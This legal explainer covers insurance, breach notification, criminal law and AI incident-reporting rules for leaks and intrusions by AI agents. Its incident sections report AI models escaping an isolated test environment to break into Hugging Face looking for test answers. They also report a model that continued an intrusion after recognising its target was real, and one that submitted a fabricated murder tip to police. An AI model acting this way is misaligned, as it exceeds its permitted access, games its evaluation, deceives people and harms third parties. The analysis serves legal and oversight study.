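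Many liability policies cover a claim only if someone makes it against the company, and the company reports it to the insurer, within set periods. The PLF's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement*, which covers lawyers in Oregon in 2026, works this way. A company that notifies its regulator on time but not its insurer can therefore lose its cover. If Spanish law governs the retailer's policy, the retailer generally has seven days from learning of the loss to tell the insurer, unless the policy allows longer.

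Coverage for response costs often depends on when the company discovered the incident. Suppose the retailer's policy expired at midnight on Saturday, after the alert was sent but before anyone had read it, and a new policy began. Beazley's form applies to an incident that the company "first discovers during the policy period", so which policy pays depends on the discovery date.

Some policies specify whose knowledge counts. A sample form from Chubb defines a control group of senior posts, including the chief executive, the chief information officer, the general counsel and the risk manager. Where discovery depends on such a group, an alert read only by a monitoring program or a junior employee does not start the period. This test is much clearer than the GDPR's test of awareness, and it probably places the retailer's discovery on Monday at the earliest. The retailer should still notify under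 both policies.

#### Approved investigators and prior consent

Under the PLF endorsement, cover may require the insurer's prior consent. Insurers often keep a list of approved law firms and investigators, and may pay only part of the bill for others, or none of it. The retailer should call its insurer's hotline before it hires anyone. It can revoke the key before calling, since no sensible insurer would want the key left active while the retailer waited for approval.

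Insurers also use price to steer companies towards approved firms. A Coalition policy for the town council of Barton-upon-Humber in England, published in March 2026, waives the retention (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays) on forensic work if the council uses Coalition's own responders. In return, Coalition gains some control over the investigation. A company whose agent runs on an unusual platform should ask in advance whether the insurer's responders can read the agent's traces.

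Most liability policies also forbid the company to admit liability or settle a claim without the insurer's consent. This needn't conflict with a breach notice, which has to state what happened but not who was at fault. The legal deadline still applies if the insurer wants more time to review the wording. The retailer should avoid releasing the vendor from liability, because an insurer that has paid the claim usually has the right to seek the money from the vendor.

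#### Truthful answers about AI

A company can lose its whole policy over a wrong answer on the application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers discovered this after a ransomware attack, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

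A company could give a false answer on its insurance application by stating that a person approves every outgoing file when its agent can send files by itself. This may be an honest mistake, because the person filling in the form may not know about an agent that the support team started using last month. The company should check with each department before it answers. If the policy requires it, the company should also tell the insurer about significant changes to an agent's permissions after the policy starts.

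A company's duty to disclose information to its insurer varies by country. UK law requires a business to make a fair presentation of the risk, which can include facts the insurer didn't ask about. If the business fails to do this, but not deliberately or recklessly, the insurer may be able to reduce its payment in proportion to the premium shortfall. For example, an insurer that charged $15,000 but would have charged $20,000 could pay 75% of the claim. Spanish law generally limits the duty to answering the insurer's questions.

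#### Security controls

Insurers can also require policyholders to maintain certain security controls as a condition of cover. Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, settled patients' claims for about $4.1 million after patient records became accessible on the internet. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, sued to recover the money, citing an exclusion for failure to follow the security practices described in the application. The court dismissed the suit in 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation first, so it did not decide whether the exclusion applied.

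A similar clause could require a company to log its agents' actions or have a person approve outgoing files. Published cyber policies don't yet seem to contain standard clauses of this kind, but insurers are revising their wording. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among those reviewing their language for autonomous systems. Promising human approval of "all" agent actions is risky for a company, because a single unapproved email could give the insurer a reason to refuse the resulting claim.

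### Claims and rulings so far

No public court ruling appears to decide whether insurance covers a leak by an AI agent, and no detailed account of such a claim appears to be public, though insurers may have paid some quietly. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Insurance Journal that there was still no leading case on the AI exclusions either. She expects the first disputes to be over errors and omissions (E&O) and directors and officers (D&O) policies, which would help the retailer's vendor more than the retailer.

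Public data on AI harm give insurers little help in pricing the risk of an agent that reads customer records. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that Romanosky and Robinson examined, 60% concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. This lack of relevant data may explain why some insurers prefer to exclude the risk and others don't mention it in their policies.

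### The retailer's loss under two policies

Suppose the retailer has a cyber policy with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 retention. Retentions vary widely, and a small-business policy from BCS Insurance for 2023–24 set them at $2,500. The costs below are invented, but the settlement uses the lowest amount the 900 Californians could seek under the state's privacy act.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
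|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Fixed price | $60,000 |
| Legal advice on notices | Spain, UK and California | $45,000 |
| Notices and call line | 12,000 people at $2 each | $24,000 |
| Identity protection | 900 people at $20 each | $18,000 |
| Dealing with regulators | No fine | $50,000 |
| Settlement with Californians | 900 people at $107 each | $96,300 |
| **Total** | | **$293,300** |

If the policy covers accidental disclosure, the insurer pays $268,300 and the retailer pays its $25,000 retention, whatever caused the leak. The insurer might pay less for the notices, because some policies cover only those the law requires. If the law required notifying only the 900 Californians, the retailer would pay another $22,200.

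Under a policy that requires an intrusion, the retailer may have to pay all $293,300 if its agent made a mistake. If the policy also covers a "reasonably suspected" intrusion, the insurer might pay $35,000 for the investigation, after the retention, while a planted instruction is still a realistic possibility. If investigators find a planted instruction, the retailer could claim the full $268,300, though the insurer might still argue that the agent's access was authorised.

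Using the insurer's own investigators wouldn't save the retailer anything here, even with a waiver like Coalition's, because the retailer would still pay the $25,000 retention on its other covered costs, which are well above that amount. The waiver helps in a smaller incident, where the investigation is the main cost.

The database key could cost the retailer more than the file. If the retailer warns all 200,000 customers because access records are missing, the extra 188,000 notices add $376,000 and bring the total to $669,300. The policy's limit is high enough to cover that, but many policies have a lower cap on response costs. If the policy capped the first four rows of the table at $250,000 after the retention, the retailer would pay $273,000 itself. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Coalition offers Canadian companies a separate limit for response costs, which leaves the main limit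 available for other claims. Keeping the database's access records for longer than 48 hours would probably have been cheaper than sending the extra notices.

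## When an agent enters another organisation's systems

The retailer had contracts with its suppliers, so it knew whom to call and could ask for records. An organisation that finds a stranger's agent in its systems has neither advantage. It may not know who was running the agent, whether for work or in a test, and that operator may learn of the intrusion weeks before the victim does.

The affected organisation keeps all its usual notification duties, but the operator appears to have no general legal duty to warn it. In several incidents in 2026, whether and when the victim heard about an intrusion depended largely on what the operator chose to do.

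### When the attacker is unknown

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had replaced those credentials and told the police, and was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected. It didn't know which model the agent used or who had run it.

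Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safety filters switched off, in an environment it had tried to isolate. The models used previously unknown software flaws and stolen credentials to get out of that environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

An affected organisation can't wait for this kind of explanation before it notifies. If the GDPR had applied and personal data had leaked, a 72-hour deadline counted from Hugging Face's announcement would have ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI came forward. HSF Kramer adds that the victim is still responsible for its security under Article 32, whoever or whatever attacked it. The intruder had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that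 a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

The operator's identity matters when the victim assesses the risk to people. The risk may be much lower if an unknown attacker turns out to be a company that can hand over its agent's trace and confirm that it has deleted the data. The victim can then update its notice. But the operator may not hold every copy. OpenAI reported on 28 July that its models had used one outside account as a relay and another to store data.

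Those were two of four accounts, on four other services, that the models entered during the incident using credentials left exposed online. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of such services directly. That is useful, but the account holder may be the controller of the data in the account, and has to rely on the service to pass on the warning.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face earlier. HSF Kramer understood that OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI says that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two teams made contact. Its statement gives no date for either event.

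### When the operator is an attacker

In Spain's first notified data breach involving an autonomous AI agent, the operator probably meant to break in. According to the AEPD's announcement of 14 September, a third party had apparently used the agent to carry out the attack, though the agent searched for flaws autonomously once it had logged in. It found one that let it change personal data and reach invoices. Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, describes the agent as acting on its own, which could suggest, contrary to the AEPD's account, that nobody directed it.

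The AEPD, which had not yet analysed the affected organisation's notice, added that the attacker's use of a well-known language model doesn't mean the model's provider designed it for attacks. It called the case a significant sign that such attacks now affect real personal data, but not evidence of a trend.

A legal duty to warn would not have helped this victim, because a criminal would ignore it. The model's provider might have had records of the agent's requests, but it probably had no relationship with the affected organisation either. A duty to warn is useful mainly when the operator is honest, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they were.

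### When the victim has noticed nothing

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The company started the review on Thursday 23 July, had identified all three incidents by Friday, and notified the organisations on Monday. By the time it published the report on 30 July, it had reached two of them. Neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

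In the most serious incident, Claude extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic didn't say whether the rows included personal data. If they did, and the GDPR applied, the organisation's 72 hours would probably have started when it received Anthropic's warning with the evidence, perhaps three months after the intrusion. The organisation that Anthropic couldn't reach would have had no deadline until it found out some other way.

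Anthropic said that it had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is fair for one model, which stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but less convincing for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that a system was real in all four runs that reached it and carried on. Anthropic also accepts that watching the logs during the tests could have revealed the problem sooner.

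#### The false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and got round restrictions to reach paid data. The incident that drew the most attention did not involve a break-in.

Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, the model filled in the police tip form on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It claimed to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

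Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out filling in forms. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police objected mainly to the company taking two months to report what had happened. The criticism seems justified, since a false lead can waste investigators' time or point them at an innocent person, and only Anthropic's records could show that this one was invented. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

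Breach notification law doesn't help here. The form was open to the public, and the model took no data from the police.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the best-documented delays. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health agency. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. All times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

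| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | |
| Wednesday 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 days |
| Thursday 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| Friday 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff first see the email | 35 and a half hours |
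| Monday 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real | 3 days |
| Tuesday 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 1 day |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 4 days |

The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page dates the entry to 18 June, which it still was in the US.

No personal records are known to have left the portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed public and non-public files. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information. OpenAI had told the agency the same, and added that it had found no evidence that the agent took credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

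#### Who was slow

OpenAI's explanation accounts for the first delay better than the second. Its staff found the incident by looking back through what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, which takes time. On 28 July the company said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and it had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. The size of the search doesn't explain why the email took another 29 days. Anthropic took three days over the same step in July, although it had far fewer runs to review and may have had simpler incidents to describe.

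Prime Minister Albanese called the incident unacceptable and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Three other government systems were also potentially compromised. Albanese had good reason to object to the 83 days between the entry and the email. His government then took nine more days to pass the news from an inbox to his office, and the released messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

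#### An intrusion reported as a vulnerability

OpenAI emailed the agency about a "security vulnerability", using an address where the public can report security problems. Staff check that inbox once a day. They treated the email as a vulnerability report and tested whether the flaw existed. The agency's head of information security told other executives about "a potential vulnerability".

But the email also showed that an outsider had already used the flaw. OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Staff who receive a vulnerability report mainly need to confirm the flaw and fix it. After an intrusion, they also have to preserve logs, find out what the intruder saw and decide whom to notify. Starting with the repair may overwrite the evidence. In this case, the logs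 they needed were already 83 days old.

The framing could also matter in law. An organisation that knows only of a weakness may have no breach to notify, as with EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. But an organisation can't argue this once it has received a written account of somebody exploiting the flaw, whatever the subject of the email. If the files had contained personal data and European law had applied, a regulator could reasonably have said that the email made the agency aware of a breach.

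In OpenAI's defence, the agency had published that address for security reports, the email described what the model had done, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Security researchers report flaws this way too. But a researcher who follows the usual rules tests only what the owner permits, and reports promptly. An operator in OpenAI's position would do better to say in the first line of the email that its agent entered the system, and on what date, and to phone the national cybersecurity agency if nobody replies that day.

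### Whether any law required a warning

Article 33 of the GDPR applies only to the controller and processors of the breached data. An operator whose agent breaks into another organisation's database is neither, so the article gives it no duty to warn. The UK, Australian and Singaporean schemes have the same gap, because they place their duties on organisations that hold the data or handle it for someone else.

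The position changes slightly if the agent brings personal data back, because the operator then holds that data and may be a controller of it. Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires a controller that got personal data from someone other than the people concerned to tell those people within a month that it has the data and where the data came from. That notice could reveal the intrusion, but it would go to the individuals and not to the organisation. The article also has an exception for cases where giving notice would take disproportionate effort. If the data later leaked from the operator's own systems, the operator would have its own breach to notify.

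California's statute comes a little closer, because a business that maintains someone else's data must tell the owner about a breach. A victim could argue that the operator "maintains" the data its agent copied. The argument is strained, because the statute concerns breaches of data the business already maintained, and the operator had none of the victim's data until the break-in.

Cybersecurity laws mostly require an organisation to report incidents affecting its own services or products. Under NIS2, organisations report incidents that disrupt their services to national authorities, which could pass on a warning, but a runaway test may not disrupt the tester's own services. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report flaws in its own product that a "malicious actor" has exploited. OpenAI's models escaped through a software flaw, and OpenAI told the software's maker about it.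 If this had happened after 11 September 2026, the maker might have had to report the flaw within 24 hours, depending on whether a model in a test counts as a malicious actor. OpenAI would have had no duty to report under that law. The EU AI Act requires some model providers to report serious incidents to authorities, but not to the victim.

The remaining possible basis for a duty to warn is negligence. Courts in common-law countries sometimes hold that a person who has created a danger, even innocently, must take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, and a warning is an obvious step. HSF Kramer expects civil claims against the organisations behind an agent to raise fewer conceptual problems than criminal charges. But courts developed this duty mainly for injury and property damage, and are more cautious about applying it to purely financial loss, such as the cost of an investigation. Negligence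 law also sets no deadline for a warning. A court would decide years later whether 29 days had been too long, and only if the victim could show that the delay caused a loss.

The next table applies these laws to the three main delays in the Medicare case. For this test, the rows on privacy law assume that the agent took personal data, and the two EU rows assume that the portal was European.

| Law | 54 days until OpenAI recorded the entry | 29 days until OpenAI sent the email | 35 and a half hours until staff saw it |
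|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's privacy law | No | No | Probably not, as the agency has 30 days to assess a suspected breach |
| GDPR | No | No | Possibly, if the 72 hours started when the email arrived |
| NIS2 | No | No | Possibly, as an early warning is due in 24 hours, but only for a significant incident |
| Negligence | Possibly, if better monitoring would have prevented a loss | Possibly, if an earlier warning would have prevented a loss | No claim against OpenAI, as this delay was the agency's own |
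| Computer misuse offences | No | No | No |

The breach laws therefore cover only the shortest delay, which was that of the victim, Services Australia. They could also count against the agency for the first 54 days, because a regulator may ask why the agency's monitoring didn't detect the intruder. They don't cover the 29 days when OpenAI had recorded the intrusion and Services Australia didn't know about it. On the facts now known, no personal data was taken, so the privacy laws wouldn't apply to any of the delays.

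An operator may still owe a warning under a contract. If it has an account with the service its agent entered, the terms may require it to report misuse. HSF Kramer advises companies to check the terms of every platform their agents use. Apart from any such contractual duty, the warnings so far have been voluntary. HSF Kramer expects prompt disclosure and cooperation with the victim, as in the Hugging Face case, to become benchmarks for judging later incidents. If so, a court hearing a negligence claim might treat them as the standard of reasonable care.

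### Whether the intrusion is a crime

A person who breaks into a computer commits an offence in most countries. An agent isn't a person, so a prosecutor has to find a human being or a company that had the required state of mind.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know that it is. HSF Kramer says the application of these requirements to an agent's operator is untested.

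An attacker who points an agent at a company's server, as somebody apparently did in Spain, easily meets the intent and knowledge requirements for an unauthorised access offence. The attacker wanted access and knew that nobody had permitted it, so it doesn't matter that the agent, which is a tool, chose its own route.

Staff who run a hacking test do intend the agent to get into computers, but only test machines, where they have permission. If they don't know that the agent can reach anything else, they neither intend nor know of any unauthorised access, even though section 1 doesn't require them to have a particular computer in mind. The Medicare case would be harder still to prosecute, since OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending, not a break-in.

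Section 3 of the Act looks more promising because it mentions recklessness. It covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair its operation or being reckless about whether the act will do so. "Doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, which could cover acting through an agent. However, recklessness is enough only for the impairment, and the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. On HSF Kramer's reading, the section wouldn't seem to apply to someone who didn't know that the agent would interact with an outside system.

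The agent's trace may include a statement that its target is real. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote this in its reasoning and continued. A prosecutor might want to treat such a statement as knowledge and attribute it to Anthropic, but companies generally acquire a guilty mind through their senior people, and no court appears to have found that software had one. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge in *Quoine*, although that was a contract case.

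The company's position gets worse once a person has read the trace. A manager who learned that an agent was inside a stranger's system and let it continue would know that the access was unauthorised. The defence could argue that the manager did nothing new, but under English law a person can be guilty for failing to deal with a danger they created. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire by accident and then done nothing about it. No court appears to have extended this reasoning to computer misuse, but it is a good reason to stop a test immediately. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

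#### The US and Australia

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has much the same gap. Its hacking offences generally apply only when a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Recklessness about damage can make the offence more serious, but only if the access was intentional. Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, but they still have to prove a violation, which generally means proving intentional access.

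Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence can apply to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, so OpenAI's location wouldn't prevent a charge over the Medicare portal. The Code might also help a prosecutor because it treats contributing substantially to access as "causing" it, and lets a court find a company at fault if its corporate culture tolerated or encouraged the offence. A single escape would be weak evidence of such a culture, but evidence that the company kept running the same test after several escapes would be stronger.

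No prosecution of an operator over the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents appears to be public.

#### Whether recklessness should be enough

Legislators could close the gap by making it an offence to run an agent recklessly. One argument for this is that the companies had switched off or left out safeguards in the hacking tests, and the victims had no say in the risk. Another is that a company that profits from testing dangerous capabilities can reasonably be held responsible for testing them badly.

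If a new offence covered accidental intrusions, fewer operators might come forward. At present an honest operator risks little criminal liability by admitting an accident, since the admission doesn't prove intent. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it went looking, and two of the victims would not otherwise have known. A company that faced criminal charges for what it found would have a reason not to look, or to delay each warning for weeks while its lawyers worked on the wording. A new offence would need some protection for operators that report quickly, or it could lengthen a delay that no breach law now limits.

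For now, a dispute is more likely to be about civil liability and to depend on records made before the test began. HSF Kramer advises companies that test capable models to decide in advance who may authorise weaker safeguards, how staff check that the environment is closed, and what evidence they keep. In Anthropic's July incidents, checking every route to the internet before the tests might have found the open connection.

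## Incident reporting rules written for AI

No breach law required OpenAI to warn Services Australia, and a leak without personal data usually falls outside those laws. Several governments have written incident rules for AI that could cover such cases. One test of each rule is whether it would require anyone to report the retailer's email, which contained 12,000 customer records and a working database key.

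No rule written for AI and now in force appears to require reporting a data leak just because an AI agent caused it. Most of these rules apply only to high-risk uses or to the developers of the most powerful models, and only when the harm is much greater than that of a typical leak. Australia is considering a duty that might cover some leaks, but the government doesn't plan to introduce the legislation until 2027.

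### The EU AI Act

#### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
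- serious harm to property or the environment.

The retailer's agent clearly malfunctioned. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. It is less clear whether the leak led to a listed outcome, and only the one about fundamental rights is likely to fit.

Read literally, that outcome covers most leaks. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to the protection of personal data, the GDPR puts that right into practice, and a company that leaks a file through poor security has probably infringed the GDPR. The Act doesn't say the infringement must be serious.

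The Commission's draft departs from the literal reading and would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its three examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people with certain names or addresses, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. None is a data leak, and the draft doesn't define "large scale". A leak of the retailer's order histories would probably fall below the threshold, but a leak of a million medical files might meet it.

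The draft's narrow reading could change in the final version, and neither version will bind courts. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 and expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

Destroying data may fit the definition of a serious incident better than leaking it. The draft treats the loss of essential records, such as patient data, as a sign of irreversible disruption if they cannot be reliably restored. An agent that wiped a hospital's only copy of its records could therefore cause a serious incident through the disruption alone. If it emailed the same records to a stranger, whether the leak qualified would depend on arguments about fundamental rights.

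#### High-risk systems

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, in the country where the incident occurred. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

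Article 73 probably doesn't apply to the retailer's support agent, because the agent probably isn't high-risk. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use. Suppose a company uses an agent for this, and the agent emails thousands of applications to the wrong people. The company would notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours. If the leak were serious enough, the agent's provider would also have to report it to the market surveillance authority.

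Article 73(9) of the EU AI Act limits incident reporting for some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. These providers must still report infringements of fundamental rights obligations, the only category of serious incident likely to cover a data leak, so the limit would not remove the need to report a leak under the Act as well as under breach notification rules.

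Before it tells the authorities, the provider also may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the Commission's draft, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. An engineer could break this rule by rewriting a leaking agent's instructions to see whether the fault disappears. Revoking a leaked key is much less likely to break it. The provider can keep a copy of the old configuration.

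Who receives an incident report depends on who made the underlying model. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a company reports to the European Commission's AI Office if it developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Exceptions include financial institutions and critical infrastructure. A small vendor that built the recruitment agent on another firm's model would normally report to the national authority.

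#### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Sources disagree about the start date for incident reporting. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, applies the deferred dates of December 2027 and August 2028 to the high-risk obligations in general. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a policy tracker entry, says incident reporting began on 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products.

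The amended text partly supports both readings. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the application dates, which defer only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the deferred part. Until it applies, Article 73 arguably covers no systems. That seems the better reading, although a cautious provider might report a death or a very large leak anyway.

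#### The largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". A company that provides such a model must tell the AI Office about any serious incident without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

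The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports, which the Commission's draft guidance doesn't cover. The deadlines mostly match those in Article 73. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

| Outcome | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of practice, largest models |
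|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement, harming people in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

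Under the code, the period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day category is the closest the EU has to a reporting rule for agents. It could cover a model that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the Act covers an unreleased model that its developer is still testing. The AI Office normally treats such reports as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. The victim has no right to a copy.

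This category is unlikely to help with the retailer's leak. The retailer and its vendor don't provide a model of this kind. The model firm might provide one, but a single misdirected email is unlikely to count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the firm may never learn that its model selected the attachment.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

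- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it.

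The retailer's leak meets none of these descriptions, and still wouldn't if the file had held every customer's driving licence number. The Medicare intrusion doesn't seem to meet any of them either. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closer to meeting the last one, because the models got out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. But OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, so it could argue that the test was designed to elicit this kind of behaviour. A regulator would also have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, and finding a flaw in a barrier isn't necessarily deception.

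New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline from 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as an incident, provided this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 dropped that trigger, which was better suited to agents, and adopted a list close to California's, apparently to keep the two states' laws consistent.

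### Australia's 18 recommendations

Australia's response to the Medicare intrusion comes closer to a rule for agents. In its *Terms of Reference* (September 2026), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked a rapid review to consider reporting obligations and thresholds, and what AI firms should have to disclose. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It hasn't published the review itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

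Three of the recommendations concern incidents like these, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes their official wording:

- Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for developers that disclose them. The model is Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what a company tells its cybersecurity agencies about an incident.
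- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal law reforms, possibly including a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

None of this is law yet. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) begins as if the regulator already existed and companies already had to report. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) more accurately notes that the published review creates no new duty. By accepting recommendation 3, the government has agreed only to consider creating a duty.

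Albanese went further in an announcement the same day, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). He said new standards would require frontier AI companies, which make the most advanced models, to notify the government of incidents rapidly. A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. A reporting duty now looks likely because the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, but it has not said publicly what would trigger the duty.

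#### What a deadline would have changed

The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that the rules might copy an existing Australian duty to disclose intrusions within 72 hours. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August. If a 72-hour deadline had started then, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email arrived. Only a duty for OpenAI to monitor its agents could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when it apparently didn't know about the intrusion.

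Bot Mutiny notes that Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

#### Whether the duty would reach an ordinary leak

The planned standards are for frontier AI companies, so they wouldn't apply to the retailer or, most likely, its vendor. The model firm might have to report the leak if it were a frontier company, knew what had happened and considered it "misaligned behaviour". That phrase could cover anything an agent does that its user didn't want, including attaching the wrong file, or only behaviour that conflicts with the developer's own safety aims. The number of reports would depend heavily on which meaning the legislation uses.

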